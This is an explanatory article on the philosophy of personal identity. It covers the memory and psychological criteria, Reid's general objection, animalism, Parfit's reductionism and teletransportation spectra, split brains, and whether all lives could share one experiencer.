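# Personal identity, the no-self view, and whether two lives could have the same experiencer

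## What is being asked when we ask whether two experiences have the same experiencer?

Personal identity is the branch of philosophy that deals with what people are and what it takes for a person to continue existing. Plato discussed it in the *Phaedo* in connection with life after death, and John Locke gave it its modern form in the seventeenth century, when he tied being the same person to consciousness. Two related disputes concern what makes an experience yours, and whether the same thing could make an experience in another life yours too. One is about whether anyone has a lasting inner self, which Buddhist philosophers and, much later, David Hume denied. The other is about whether every conscious life has the same experiencer, as a few writers have held.

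Suppose that ten years after you die, a couple you never met has a daughter. She remembers nothing of you and does not resemble you, no part of your body went into hers, and nothing you did affected her birth. Suppose also that someone tells you, before you die, that you will live that girl's life, so that when she burns her hand on a stove, you will be the one who feels it.

Suppose someone tells you that you and a girl with a burnt hand have the same experiencer. It is hard to say what you have learned. The speaker does not predict that the girl will recognise your house or share your dislike of olives. Someone who thinks the claim is nonsense expects the same girl, with the same brain and the same burnt hand, so examining her could not settle their disagreement.

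Perhaps the claim adds nothing. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines knowing that several trees are growing together on a hill and then learning that there is a copse there. He would learn something about the word "copse" but nothing new about the trees. If claims about who is who work the same way, the speaker has only proposed an odd use of the word "you". But Parfit also thinks that things could have been different. If each of us were a soul, or what he calls a Cartesian Ego (an indivisible mental thing that could lose its link to one body and still exist), then which Ego feels the burn would be a real fact beyond everything you already knew about the girl. He sees no good evidence that we are such things.

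Thomas Clark half accepts the claim in *Death, Nothingness, and Subjectivity* (1994), a cover article for *The Humanist* that describes nearly the same case. A man's brain dies while he is in suspended animation, and some time later a new consciousness arises somewhere with no causal link to him. Clark says that nobody survives this, but that experience continues without a felt gap, which he calls generic subjective continuity, and that the dead man does not pass into a blank. He would therefore not say that you, the particular person, will live the girl's life, but he would say that you should not expect nothingness.

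### Being the same and being alike

Part of the difficulty is that "same" has two senses. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, which makes them qualitatively identical, but they are not numerically identical, because they are two things rather than one. If you paint one of them red, it is no longer qualitatively the same, but it is still numerically the same ball. Both senses can appear in one remark, such as "since her accident, she is no longer the same person". On Parfit's reading, she is numerically the same woman, but her character has changed. He similarly allows that he might be a different person after his marriage, without meaning that he would have ceased to exist.

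Eric Olson's *Personal Identity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a woman called Baffles who, after an accident, loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character. Asking whether she is a different person from the one she used to be assumes that she existed before. Asking whether she still exists, or whether the accident ended her existence and someone else is now in the hospital bed, is much more drastic.

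The claim about the girl is of the drastic kind, so her being unlike you does not refute it by itself. As Marya Schechtman observes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal identity* (2017), a woman of fifty has largely different matter, looks, beliefs and values from those she had at ten, yet we may judge without hesitation that she is the same person. Perfect likeness would not establish the claim either, since two exactly alike billiard balls are still two balls.

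People who have never studied philosophy seem to keep the two ideas apart well when the questions let them. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a railway worker named Phineas survives an iron spike through the head and turns from kind to cruel, or from cruel to kind. Participants rated which of two onlookers they sided with, one of whom thinks that the original man no longer exists. On a seven-point scale, where higher scores meant siding with that onlooker, the average was 3.32 when Phineas became worse and 2.65 when he became better. These ratings alone would suggest that moral decline can help to end a person's existence. But when the researchers simply asked how many people the story described, leaving out the onlookers and the doctors, 92% answered "one" when he became worse and 93% when he became better.

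In another of their experiments, Jim, an accountant, receives replacement brain tissue. Participants were less ready to agree that he was "still Jim" if he had no memories afterwards than if his mind was unchanged. Even so, 91% of those who read the memory-loss version counted one person. This is evidence about what people mean by "same person", but a majority can be wrong about what it takes to survive. The stories also follow a single living body throughout. The girl's case lacks even that, so the results help little with it.

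### Persisting, belonging together, and mattering

Even when the meaning of "same" is settled, asking whether two experiences have the same experiencer can mean several different things. Olson lists about seven questions under the heading of personal identity and thinks they are largely independent. Three of them, or closely related questions, matter for the girl's case.

The persistence question is what it takes for you to exist at another time. In Olson's version, we point to you now, describe someone or something that exists at another time, and ask whether we have picked out two things or one thing twice. The question is about what being you consists in, not what counts as evidence of it. Matching fingerprints may justify a court in concluding that a criminal is you, but you could survive losing all your fingers, so being you doesn't consist in having those fingerprints.

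The words "or something" also matter. Philosophers often ask only which past or future *person* is you. That leaves open whether you were ever an embryo or could end up in an irreversible vegetative state, because on the most common definitions neither an embryo nor a human being in that state is a person. The girl begins as a newborn who cannot yet reason or think of herself as herself, so if you will live her whole life, you must at one stage be that newborn as well as later being the person she grows into.

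Most philosophers who have written on persistence since the early twentieth century have appealed to psychological continuity, which means overlapping chains of mental states such as memories, beliefs and intentions. Others appeal to the continued life of an organism, and a few, such as Trenton Merricks, hold that there are no informative conditions for persistence. No chain of memories or living body connects you to the girl, so anyone who thinks persistence requires one or the other will say that she is not you.

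What makes several experiences *at one time* belong together is a different question. *The Unity of Consciousness* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) describes a driver, Mary, waiting at a red light. She sees protesters crossing, feels the warm steering wheel and hears "Goodnight Irene" on the radio. There is something it is like for her to have all these experiences at once, which philosophers call phenomenal unity. Subject unity is the simpler fact that the experiences all belong to Mary.

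Many philosophers have held that subject unity guarantees phenomenal unity, so that all the conscious experiences a subject has at a time are necessarily experienced together. You do not feel a stranger's toothache alongside the taste of your own tea. If one experiencer nevertheless has both experiences at the same time, then subject unity can hold without phenomenal unity, and the principle is false.

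The question of what matters in survival is about reasons. Olson imagines that surgeons are about to put your brain into his head, that neither of you can prevent it, and that the resulting person will be in terrible pain unless one of you pays a large sum beforehand. If you are both entirely selfish, which of you has a reason to pay? The natural answer is whichever of you will be that person. Parfit and others instead think that your reason for concern comes from your psychological links to the later person, and that these links would give you that reason even if the later person were not you.

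So deciding whether the girl is you does not settle how you should feel about her. You might accept that she will be you and still wonder why you should save money for her rather than for some other child, when she will have none of your memories or plans.

### Person, experiencer, self and stream

Philosophers use several words for the thing that is supposed to be present in both lives. One is "person", which Locke defined as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and that can think of itself as the same thing at different times and places. This definition specifies what a being must be able to do to count as a person, but leaves open what kind of thing does it. Philosophers have proposed organisms, brains, immaterial souls and bundles of mental events, with no consensus. The word's meaning has also changed. Rory Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*,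 points out that it can now mean any human being, self-conscious or not, and that in law a corporation can count as a person.

An experiencer, or subject of experience, is whatever has an experience, if anything does. Madden compares experiences to the Cheshire Cat's grin. A grin with no cat is absurd because a grin is by its nature the grin of something, and on the traditional view a pain or a smell also belongs to something by its nature. The opposing view, the no-bearer theory, holds that experiences simply occur and that belonging to something is no part of their nature. The word "experiencer" also leaves open what kind of thing has the experience, which could be an animal, a brain or a soul.

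"Self" is the worst of these words. Madden calls its use "anarchic", and Olson avoids it altogether. In the dispute over whether there are selves, it has the fairly definite meaning of a lasting inner owner of experiences and author of actions, distinct from the experiences and from the body. Someone can deny that such selves exist and still believe in experiencers, for example by holding that when a person sits in a chair, the human animal sitting there is what feels it.

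A stream of consciousness is a run of experiences in which each flows into the next without a break. If dreamless sleep is a break, an ordinary life contains thousands of streams, so a stream is not the same thing as a person or an organism.

There may even be two streams of experience in one organism at one time. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic result in a patient whose speech depends on the left hemisphere. The word "hot" appears on the patient's left, where only the right hemisphere receives it, and "dog" appears on the right. The patient reports seeing "dog", while the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, draws a fire. Neither response combines the words into "hot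 dog". In the paper's own tests, three patients with a complete cut showed this kind of disconnection, while a fourth, who had kept about a centimetre of the band, showed none.

These tests measure whether information crosses from one side to the other, and it takes a further inference to conclude that there are two streams of consciousness. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter describes the intuition that such a patient has two minds, each a centre of conscious agency, and a second intuition, in tension with the first, that the patient is still one person, one of us. In her encyclopedia entry *Split brains* (2017), she traces most of the resistance to the first intuition to the fact that the patient does not appear to be two people. If both intuitions are right, the patient is one organism and one person with two streams of consciousness.

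The opposite case is a stream of experience with no lasting self. Hume took each of us to be a bundle of perceptions, and according to a Buddhist verse that Parfit quotes, mind and matter exist but contain no person. Madden gives a sense of what this would be like from the inside. When he sits back and closes his eyes, he finds bodily sensations, drifting afterimages, the sound of a distant engine and a stale taste of coffee, but nothing that seems to be their owner, though he does not conclude that there is no owner.

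### How many experiencers there are

In *I Am You* (2004), the American philosopher Daniel Kolak sorted the possible answers into three and gave them names that others have since adopted. He wrote about persons, but the names work just as well for experiencers. Applying them to experiencers is more useful because whether a newborn is a person does not matter to the case of the girl.

Closed individualism is the view that each life has one lasting experiencer, which no other life shares. Most people hold this view, which Kolak calls the traditional, commonsense one.

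Empty individualism is the view that there is no lasting experiencer, even within one life. Kolak attributes it to the Buddha, Hume and Parfit, though Parfit fits awkwardly, because he holds that persons exist and denies only that they exist separately from bodies and mental events.

Open individualism is the view that all conscious lives have the same experiencer. Kolak defends it, arguing that none of the borders between people separates one subject from another, and he finds versions of it in the Upanishads, the medieval philosopher Averroës and the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. Arnold Zuboff holds the same view, which he calls universalism. Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* quotes him as saying that the lives and bodies of all conscious beings are "equally yours and mine".

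The scheme allows for one experiencer per life or one for all lives, but a believer in reincarnation may think that there are many experiencers, each of which passes through several lives. Most people who heard the claim about the girl would suppose the speaker meant this. On this view, the claim singles her out, because your soul goes to her and not to the boy next door.

On the closed view, each life has its own experiencer, so the claim that you will live the girl's life after you die is false. On the empty view it is also false, but so, strictly speaking, is the thought that a lasting experiencer who is reading this sentence will wake up in your bed tomorrow. On the open view the claim is true but much less surprising, because you have no special tie to the girl. You are already living the life of the boy next door in whatever sense you will live hers.

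## Does being the same person consist in memory and psychological continuity?

The usual reason for denying that you will live the girl's life is that nothing in her mind comes from yours. She will not remember your childhood or finish anything you meant to do. That is a good reason only if being the same person over time consists in links of this kind, an idea that goes back to Locke.

In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke imagines that a prince's soul, carrying the consciousness of the prince's past life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. Locke thinks everyone can see that the result is the same person as the prince and answers only for what the prince did. But he is not the same *man* as the prince. By a man Locke means an animal of a certain shape, which stays the same animal as long as one continuing life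 organises its changing matter, just as an oak stays the same oak from sapling to great tree. The cobbler's body is still the same animal, so to everyone except himself he is still the cobbler.

The soul matters very little on Locke's account. He also imagines one body with two consciousnesses that don't communicate, one active by day and the other by night, and he counts two persons there even if they share a single soul. He says that if he remembered Noah's flood as he remembered the Thames overflowing the previous winter, he would have no doubt that he was the one who saw it. Much of his interest is in responsibility. He calls "person" a "forensic term", a word for assigning actions and their merit to someone, and he thinks that punishing Socrates awake for what only Socrates asleep had thought would be like punishing one twin for what the other did.

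Later philosophers condensed this into the memory criterion. As Olson states it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person at one time and a person at a later time are the same person if and only if the later one can remember at least one of the earlier one's experiences. It is uncertain whether Locke held exactly this view, but it is the one his critics attacked.

### The general who forgot the orchard

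The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that the view led to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* quotes his example of a soldier. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes a brave officer, who remembers the flogging when he captures an enemy flag. Late in life he becomes a general, who remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the flogging.

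On the memory criterion, the officer is the boy and the general is the officer. Identity is transitive (if x is y and y is z, then x is z), so the general is the boy. But the general cannot remember what happened to the boy, so on the same criterion he is not the boy. For this contradiction to follow, the general must also have forgotten the rest of his boyhood, since a single memory of it would make him the boy. Olson's version meets this condition, because its old woman has forgotten everything about her youth, including a library fine that, as a middle-aged lawyer, she could still remember paying.

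The natural repair is to count indirect memory connections too. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes direct memory connections, which hold when someone can now remember an earlier experience, from continuity of memory, which needs only an overlapping chain of such connections. Each day, most adults remember some of what they experienced the day before. An unbroken chain therefore connects the general to the boy, even though the general can't remember the boy's experiences.

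In a note to *Memory*, his modernised text of Reid, Jonathan Bennett suggests that Locke never needed the repair. Locke may have meant only that remembering is sufficient for identity, and may have taken the transitivity of identity for granted as elementary logic. If so, the general is the boy because he is the officer and the officer is the boy, and his forgetting is no evidence against it. This reading is charitable, but it is hard to reconcile with Locke's remark that whatever he cannot recollect belongs to him no more than if some other being had done it.

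### Memory without the "I"

Bishop Joseph Butler had already raised a different problem in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), arguing that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute" personal identity. Suppose that two brothers both seem to remember scoring the winning goal in the same school final. Only one scored it, and only he really remembers it. The other has an illusion, perhaps a vivid one. If the scorer's memory is genuine partly because *he* scored the goal, we have used identity to explain memory, and we cannot then use memory to explain identity.

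Butler's objection threatens only one half of the criterion, the claim that remembering is enough to make someone the same person. As Olson points out, it is not circular to hold that you could not survive without being able to remember anything.

In 1970 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker answered by replacing memory with quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the experience need not have been yours. On Parfit's definition, you have an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if you seem to remember having it, someone did have it, and your apparent memory depends causally on that experience in the right kind of way. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of your own experiences.

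Nobody currently has quasi-memories of other people's lives, so Parfit imagines a case in which surgeons copy some of the memory traces in Paul's brain into Jane's. She wakes up seeming to remember a flash of lightning in Venice that forked and struck both a church bell tower and the red funnel of a passing tug. Jane has never been to Italy, but Paul remembers the lightning too and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Jane would be wrong to dismiss her apparent memory as a delusion or to conclude that she was there. She knows from the inside a little of what it was like to be Paul that day. She might sometimes clearly remember a tune without knowing whether she or Paul had heard it.

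So the rest of remembering can occur without the belief "this happened to me", which comes automatically with our memories. Jane does not become Paul by acquiring a few of his memories, because Parfit counts only overlapping chains of very many connections. The definition depends heavily on the phrase "in the right kind of way". If the phrase could only be explained as "in the way that your own experiences cause your own memories", the definition would be circular again. Parfit accepts that he must describe the right kind of cause without mentioning who anyone is. It seems possible to describe a causal route through traces in a brain that way.

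Butler and Reid had another objection, which quasi-memory does not answer. Reid found it absurd that a lasting person's identity should consist in thoughts and memories, which do not last. Butler held that a tree with no particle in common with the tree of fifty years ago is the same tree only in a "loose and popular" sense, good enough for deciding who owns it, whereas persons are the same in a strict sense. If Butler is right, a person's identity cannot consist in a chain of passing states, however long. Against this, Parfit describes a wooden ship whose owners have replaced every plank over fifty years while it floated in harbour. Most people would call it the same ship without feeling that they were speaking loosely. Butler therefore has to show that persons are different from ships. His chief evidence is that each of us, on reflection, is certain of being the same person over time, but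 someone who thinks identity consists in a chain of mental states could also explain that certainty.

### From memory to the whole mind

Even with relays and quasi-memories, no memory connects you to some parts of your life. For example, you will never recall anything that happened to you while you slept dreamlessly last night. Olson argues that the memory criterion therefore absurdly implies that someone else was in your bed.

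Shoemaker's solution was not to rely on memory alone. A later being is psychologically connected with you as you are now if your current mental states largely cause hers, in the right sort of way. Memory is one such causal link, and a belief that causes itself to continue is another. You still believed that your sister lived in Leeds when you were fast asleep at three in the morning, and you believe it at breakfast because you believed it then. The sleeper and the person at breakfast are therefore connected, although the sleeper was not experiencing anything.

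Parfit adds the link between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and the persistence of desires and traits of character. He then builds up his definitions in steps:

- Psychological connectedness is the holding of particular direct links. It comes in degrees, and between one day and the next there might be several thousand of them or only one.
- Strong connectedness holds when there are enough direct links. Parfit thinks that nobody could say precisely how many are enough, but he claims that half the usual number will do, the usual number being what nearly all real people have from each day to the next.
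- Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.
- Relation R is psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause.

Some invented figures help to show how connectedness and continuity come apart. Suppose that 5,000 direct links join each day of an ordinary life to the next, and that each further day removes 5% of those that are left. After 10 further days about 60% remain. After 13 it is 51%, and after 14 it is 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49%, so you are no longer strongly connected to the person who got up that first morning. Within six months fewer than one of the original 5,000 links would be left. But every day still has its full 5,000 links to the day after, so the chain never breaks, and psychological continuity holds over twenty years as securely as over a week. (Real minds do not fade at a constant rate. Some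 beliefs last from primary school to the grave.)

The same figures show why strong connectedness cannot itself be what identity consists in. You are strongly connected to yourself ten days ago, and you were then strongly connected to yourself ten days before that, but you are not strongly connected to yourself twenty days ago. This is the general's problem again. Continuity avoids it because joining two chains of strong connections end to end makes a longer chain.

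According to Parfit's Psychological Criterion, someone today is the same person as someone at a past time if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched, as it would if one mind somehow continued in two people. Memory no longer has a special role, and Parfit notes that someone who accepts the criterion could hold, against Locke, that a person survives complete amnesia if enough of the rest of the mind remains.

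### Which causes count

Whether the prince could really end up in the cobbler's body depends on what counts as the "right kind of cause". Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. His companion later tells him what the companion shouted just before the fall, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. His apparent memory is accurate, since he did hear it. But Parfit adds that people never remember their last few experiences before a blow like that, so the climber's impression must come from what his companion told him, and it isn't a memory of the shout.

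That might suggest what Parfit calls the Narrow version of the criterion, which allows only the normal cause. The Wide version allows any reliable cause, and the Widest allows any cause at all. All three give the same answers in everyday life. The normal cause of memory involves the continued existence of a brain, so on the Narrow version you cannot continue to exist unless your brain does.

The versions differ on whether a machine could move you to another body. If a machine erased the mental contents of someone else's brain, copied all of yours onto it and then erased yours, the person with that brain would wake up with your beliefs, plans and apparent memories. Olson reports that Shoemaker thinks you would have moved to a new body, while Peter Unger, who also defends psychological continuity, thinks you would not. Teletransportation, in which a scanner destroys your body and a machine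 elsewhere builds an exact copy, raises the same issue. On the Narrow version you die in the scanner, and on the other two you travel to the new location.

Parfit supported the Wide version when his book first appeared, but he withdrew his support in a later printing because he had come to think there was no need to choose. He compares the case with artificial eyes. If a lens and a tiny computer gave a blind person visual experiences that depended reliably on the light around her, we could argue about whether she was really *seeing*, but what she had would be just as good. Similarly, if an unusual cause meant that the later person was not you, the result might still be as good as survival. The comparison works well for people who mainly want certain things to go on happening, which is roughly what we want from eyesight, but those who want above all to *be there* will think it leaves out what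 they care about most.

### Are we animals instead?

Locke distinguishes the person in the cobbler's body from the man, who is a human animal, but he says little about how the two are related. According to animalism, the main rival of the psychological view, you *are* the animal. Most animalists hold that you persist for as long as the animal does, whatever happens to your mind.

The view that psychological continuity is necessary for your existence conflicts with some ordinary beliefs. When parents look at an ultrasound of a twelve-week-old fetus, they take themselves to be seeing someone who will one day talk to them. But a fetus that young has no mental life for anyone to be continuous with, so the view implies that you were never a fetus. It also implies that a patient in an irreversible vegetative state no longer exists, although a living human being is in the bed.

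Francescotti (2005), in *Fetuses, Corpses and the Psychological Approach to Personal Identity*, replies that a psychological theory need only state what it takes to go on existing *as a person*. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. Every wife is necessarily married, but a woman who is a wife could still have existed unmarried. In the same way, you might once have existed as a fetus without yet being a person. This answers the objection about the fetus, but Olson and David Mackie, another critic of the psychological view, point out that Francescotti's version allows that you could outlast your own mind, which defenders of the view typically want to deny. The theory also no longer settles when you begin and end, which is what most people wanted to know.

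Animalists also have a more ambitious argument, the too-many-thinkers objection. There is a human animal in your chair, with your brain in its head, and a healthy adult human animal can presumably think. If the psychological view is correct, you are not that animal, because it was once an embryo with no psychology and you were not, so two beings are reading this sentence. The animal's thoughts are just like yours, so by Locke's definition it is a person too, and not all people persist by psychological continuity. It also seems that you could never find out which of the two you are, since any reasoning that persuaded you that you were not the animal would persuade the animal as well.

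The most common reply is that human animals do not think at all. Olson objects that if human animals cannot think, it is hard to see how any organism could. He adds that we would then share our location with creatures physically just like conscious beings but with no mental life. Shoemaker argues that organisms cannot have mental states because they persist in the wrong way, but his explanation is very controversial.

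Another reply, whose best-known defender is Harold Noonan, accepts that the animal thinks. It holds that nothing counts as a person unless it persists by psychological continuity, and that the word "I" refers only to persons. When the animal thinks "I am a person", it is therefore thinking about you, and its thought is true. You can then work out from the meaning of "I" that you are not the animal. This removes the worry about knowledge, but it leaves the two thinkers in the chair and has the odd consequence that one of them cannot think about itself in the first person.

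A few philosophers, whom Olson calls new animalists, accept that we are organisms but think that organisms persist by psychological continuity. This lets them say that you go with your brain. Suppose surgeons move your brain into another person's head, and your memories, plans and character go with it. The person who wakes up is convinced that they are you, and most philosophy teachers and students feel that this is correct. New animalists would agree, because they think the surgeons have cut an organism down to the size of a brain and then given it new parts.

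This transplant case counts most heavily against the ordinary kind of animalism. On that view, you are an organism, and the surgeons have moved one of your organs, as they would in transplanting a liver. You stay behind with an empty head, and the other patient now has your memories. Animalists generally admit that this is hard to believe, but answer that other considerations outweigh it. They also try to weaken the intuition with a case in which a tumour will kill you unless surgeons replace your brain with a healthy donated one, which will wipe out your memories and preferences. They argue that you might survive this, though with a terrible loss. If so, it is not obvious that a person always goes with the brain. This seems fair, but it is easier to believe that you would survive the loss of your brain when it has been destroyed than when it is alive in someone else who has your memories.

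Animalists are in a minority. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions, including whether they favored a biological view of personal identity, a psychological view, or a view on which it involves a further fact beyond body and mind. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 19.07% accepted or leaned towards the biological view, and 15.60% chose only that view.

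The disagreement makes little difference to how we count people in daily life. Parfit remarks that believers in the physical and psychological criteria agree about most actual lives, and would start to disagree only if, for instance, people began to use teletransportation. But they can also disagree about actual cases, such as fetuses and patients in a vegetative state.

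## Is personal identity anything over and above facts about bodies and minds?

An animalist and a defender of psychological continuity disagree about what makes you the child who once went to your school. But they can agree that it is something about a body or a mind, and that someone who knew all such facts would have nothing left to discover about whether you are that child. Parfit calls this shared view reductionism. On this view, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a certain body and a series of connected thoughts, feelings and other events. Anyone who rejects reductionism believes there is a further fact about who is who, which the facts about bodies and minds don't settle. The claim that you will live the girl's life seems to need such a fact, since nothing bodily or mental connects you with her.

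### Statues, nations and witches

Parfit distinguishes three versions of the view, including identifying reductionism, on which a person simply is a body. He finds this too simple, for a reason that also applies to statues. Melting down a bronze statue destroys the statue but not the lump of bronze, so the two cannot be the same thing, even though the statue consists of nothing but the bronze. He prefers constitutive reductionism, on which a person is distinct from her body and her experiences, since she is what has them, but her existence just consists in theirs.

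Eliminative reductionists hold that there are no persons, a view Parfit finds in some Buddhist texts. He agrees that we should sometimes deny that a supposed kind of thing exists, since there were never any witches, only persecuted women. But it would be strange to deny that nations exist. The existence of France consists in people living together in certain ways on a certain territory, and a historian who knew everything these people had said and done would know the history of France. Still, France exists, and Parfit thinks we should say the same about ourselves.

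These versions differ mostly in wording. On any of them, if you know everything about the bodies and the mental events and still wonder whether someone is the same person, you are wondering how to describe facts you already know, like a walker who has seen every tree on a hill and does not know whether to call them a copse.

### Describing a life without mentioning anyone

If a person's existence consists in other things, we might expect to be able to describe those things without mentioning the person. Parfit at first claimed that we could describe all of reality in this impersonal way. The idea owes much to Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century physicist and writer of aphorisms, who thought that Descartes had gone too far in treating "I think" as beyond doubt. In his view, Descartes should have said "it thinks", as we say "it thunders", where "it" doesn't refer to anything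 that does the thundering.

Bernard Williams pointed out a difficulty with describing thoughts without mentioning thinkers. Suppose one thought occurs that the soup is too hot, and another that it is too cold. Unless we know whether they occur in one life or two, we don't know whether someone has changed her mind or two people disagree. It may seem that we could only say which by naming a thinker, but Parfit replied that we could mention a body instead, and say that in the life that depends directly on *this* body there is a thought that the soup is too hot.

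Other philosophers object that experiences need owners. Sydney Shoemaker, a reductionist himself, compares an experience to a dent, which must be in some surface. John McDowell doubts that thinking could occur with nobody doing it, like a state of the weather. Parfit (1999), in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, replies by imagining beings who are like us except that they have no concept of a person, or of anything that has experiences. They name sequences of thoughts, experiences and acts, with each sequence depending on one body. Where we would say that Tenzing climbed Everest, they would say that in Tenzing there was a climbing of Everest, and instead of "I am angry" they would say "Anger has arisen here."

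Parfit accepts that these beings would be subjects of experience. But he thinks that they would understand their experiences as well as we understand ours, and that we could teach them the concept of a person by building it out of things they already understood. A reductionist could then explain what a person is without presupposing that concept.

He also offers chess as an alternative to the dent. A dent needs a surface, but a surface does not consist of its dents. A chess move needs a game, and could not have been a move in any other game, yet the game consists of its moves. Experiences might likewise be unable to occur without a person and still be part of what the person consists in. If so, reductionists can agree that experiences need owners and need only deny that the owner is something separate, like a soul.

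After Quassim Cassam pointed out that many of our thoughts are about ourselves, Parfit gave up the claim that an impersonal description could be complete. A full report of your thought "I am late" has to say whom the thought is about, so it has to mention you. Parfit answers that a full report of the thought "That is my audio system" must likewise mention the audio system, and nobody infers that the system is anything more than its components working together.

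Some philosophers hold that every event must be a change in some underlying thing. Even if this is true of experiences, it doesn't follow that there is one such thing for each person. Parfit quotes Thomas Nagel's suggestion that the underlying thing might be "an all-pervading world soul", which certain kinds of physical activity affect wherever they occur. So the claim that experiences must occur in something doesn't help us decide whether yours and the girl's occur in the same thing.

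### The trip to Mars

Reductionism becomes troubling when you apply it to your own future. In Parfit's version of teletransportation, you press a button on Earth, and a scanner destroys your brain and body while recording the state of every cell. A radio signal carries the information to Mars in three minutes, and a machine there builds a body out of new matter. The person who steps out has the cut you got on your lip while shaving that morning, and he remembers pressing the button.

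Defenders of the Wide and Narrow psychological criteria disagree about whether teletransportation moves you or replaces you with a replica. But they can agree about every cell and every memory. If there is no soul whose location they could be disputing, it is hard to see how the two outcomes would differ. Parfit concludes that there is only one outcome, which the two sides describe differently.

Suppose next that the scanner leaves your body intact. You walk out of the cubicle and complain that the machine is broken. The attendant tells you that it has worked, and that you can talk to yourself on Mars by video. Unfortunately the scanner has damaged your heart, and you will die within a few days. There are now two people, and when you pinch yourself the man on Mars feels nothing, so it is a real question whether some future pain will be yours or his. Parfit therefore does not claim that being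 you and being exactly like you always come to the same thing. (He does claim that dying on Earth while your replica lives on for forty years would be about as good as ordinary survival, which is much more controversial.)

### From you to Greta Garbo

Most people can decide whether they think they would survive the trip to Mars. Parfit makes the question harder by placing the trip at the end of a range of cases, which he calls the Physical Spectrum. In each case, surgeons replace some proportion of your cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. At one end they replace none, and at the other they replace all, which amounts to teletransportation.

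Suppose you think that the person on Mars would not be you. You would presumably survive the replacement of 1% of your cells, and it would be odd to insist that you would survive the replacement of 99%. If there is always an answer to whether you survive, even around 50%, there must be some critical percentage. No experiment could reveal it, because whoever wakes up would be inclined to believe that he is you, even if he were a mere replica.

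Many people would rather revise their judgment about the Mars case and say that you survive throughout the range because your memories and character survive. Williams's example of a prisoner whose captor wipes his mind before hurting him inclines people towards the opposite view, that an intact brain is enough for survival.

The Combined Spectrum rules out both replies. Scientists have recorded the state of every cell in Greta Garbo's brain and body when she was thirty, and surgeons replace some of your cells with copies of hers instead of duplicates of your own. The more cells they replace, the more the resulting person resembles her. Near the beginning of the spectrum, someone wakes up with slightly different eyes, a few apparent memories of Garbo's life and a new liking for acting. Near the far end, the person who wakes up is like Garbo in almost every way but keeps a few of your habits.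 At the end, the scientists destroy your brain and body and make a replica of Garbo out of new matter.

Parfit's argument from this range of cases runs roughly as follows:

1. If the surgeons replace nothing, the person who wakes up is you.
2. If they replace everything, the person who wakes up is not you.
3. So if "Will it be me?" has a yes-or-no answer in every case, there are two neighbouring cases somewhere in the range such that you wake up in one and someone else wakes up in the other.
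4. Neighbouring cases differ only by a few cells and one small psychological change, and nobody could ever find out where the line fell.
5. If a person does not exist separately from a brain, a body and a series of mental events, nothing could turn so small a difference into the difference between your living and your dying.
6. We have no good evidence that persons do exist separately in this way, and some evidence that they do not.
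7. So in some of the middle cases it is neither true nor false that the person who wakes up will be you.

Step 3 is just logic. If the answer is yes in the first of a thousand successive cases and no in the last, it must change somewhere. Parfit accepts that steps 4 and 5 fall short of proof. He says that a hidden line is not incoherent, only harder to believe in than his own conclusion. In support of step 6, he argues that if each of us were an indivisible Ego on which our psychology depended, we would expect the patient to stay entirely herself as the surgeons replaced more of her brain, until at some point she became a completely different person all at once. What we know about brains suggests instead that memory and character can survive to any degree.

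Very few people would question step 2, but it matters a great deal for the girl. Parfit thinks Garbo's replica would not be you, because there would be no connection of any kind between you and her. We described you and the girl as unconnected in the same way. Someone who thinks that every conscious life has the same experiencer will answer yes at every point on the spectrum, and so needs neither a hidden line nor an unanswerable question. Using Parfit's argument against that view therefore assumes that the view is false.

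### Questions with no answer

Parfit calls a question like the one in the middle of the spectrum *empty*, meaning that its different answers are only different descriptions of the same course of events. Suppose that a club meets for several years and then stops, and some of its members later start a club with the same name and rules. If the rules do not cover this situation, there may be no answer to whether it is the old club or a new one exactly like it, even if we know everything that happened. We can still choose an answer if we need one, but we would be making a decision rather than a discovery. For example, the law might treat an audio system as the same system provided that its new components cost less than half the original price.

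In *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings* (2015), Olson remarks that "no answer" is a misleading phrase, because if it is neither definitely raining nor definitely not raining, saying so is the correct answer to whether it is raining. He also shows that it is hard to say which cases have no straight answer. In later work, Parfit proposed that a future person is you if he alone is psychologically continuous with you and this is because he has enough of your brain. He is not you if he neither is uniquely continuous with you nor has enough of your brain. On this proposal, there is no answer in any other case.

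Suppose a machine copies your mental states into someone else's brain and leaves yours alone. You are no longer the only person continuous with your earlier self, so on Parfit's proposal there is no answer to whether you survived. Yet the procedure did you no more harm than an MRI scan. Olson tries several repairs, and the one that avoids both this result and contradiction leaves far fewer unanswerable cases than Parfit wanted.

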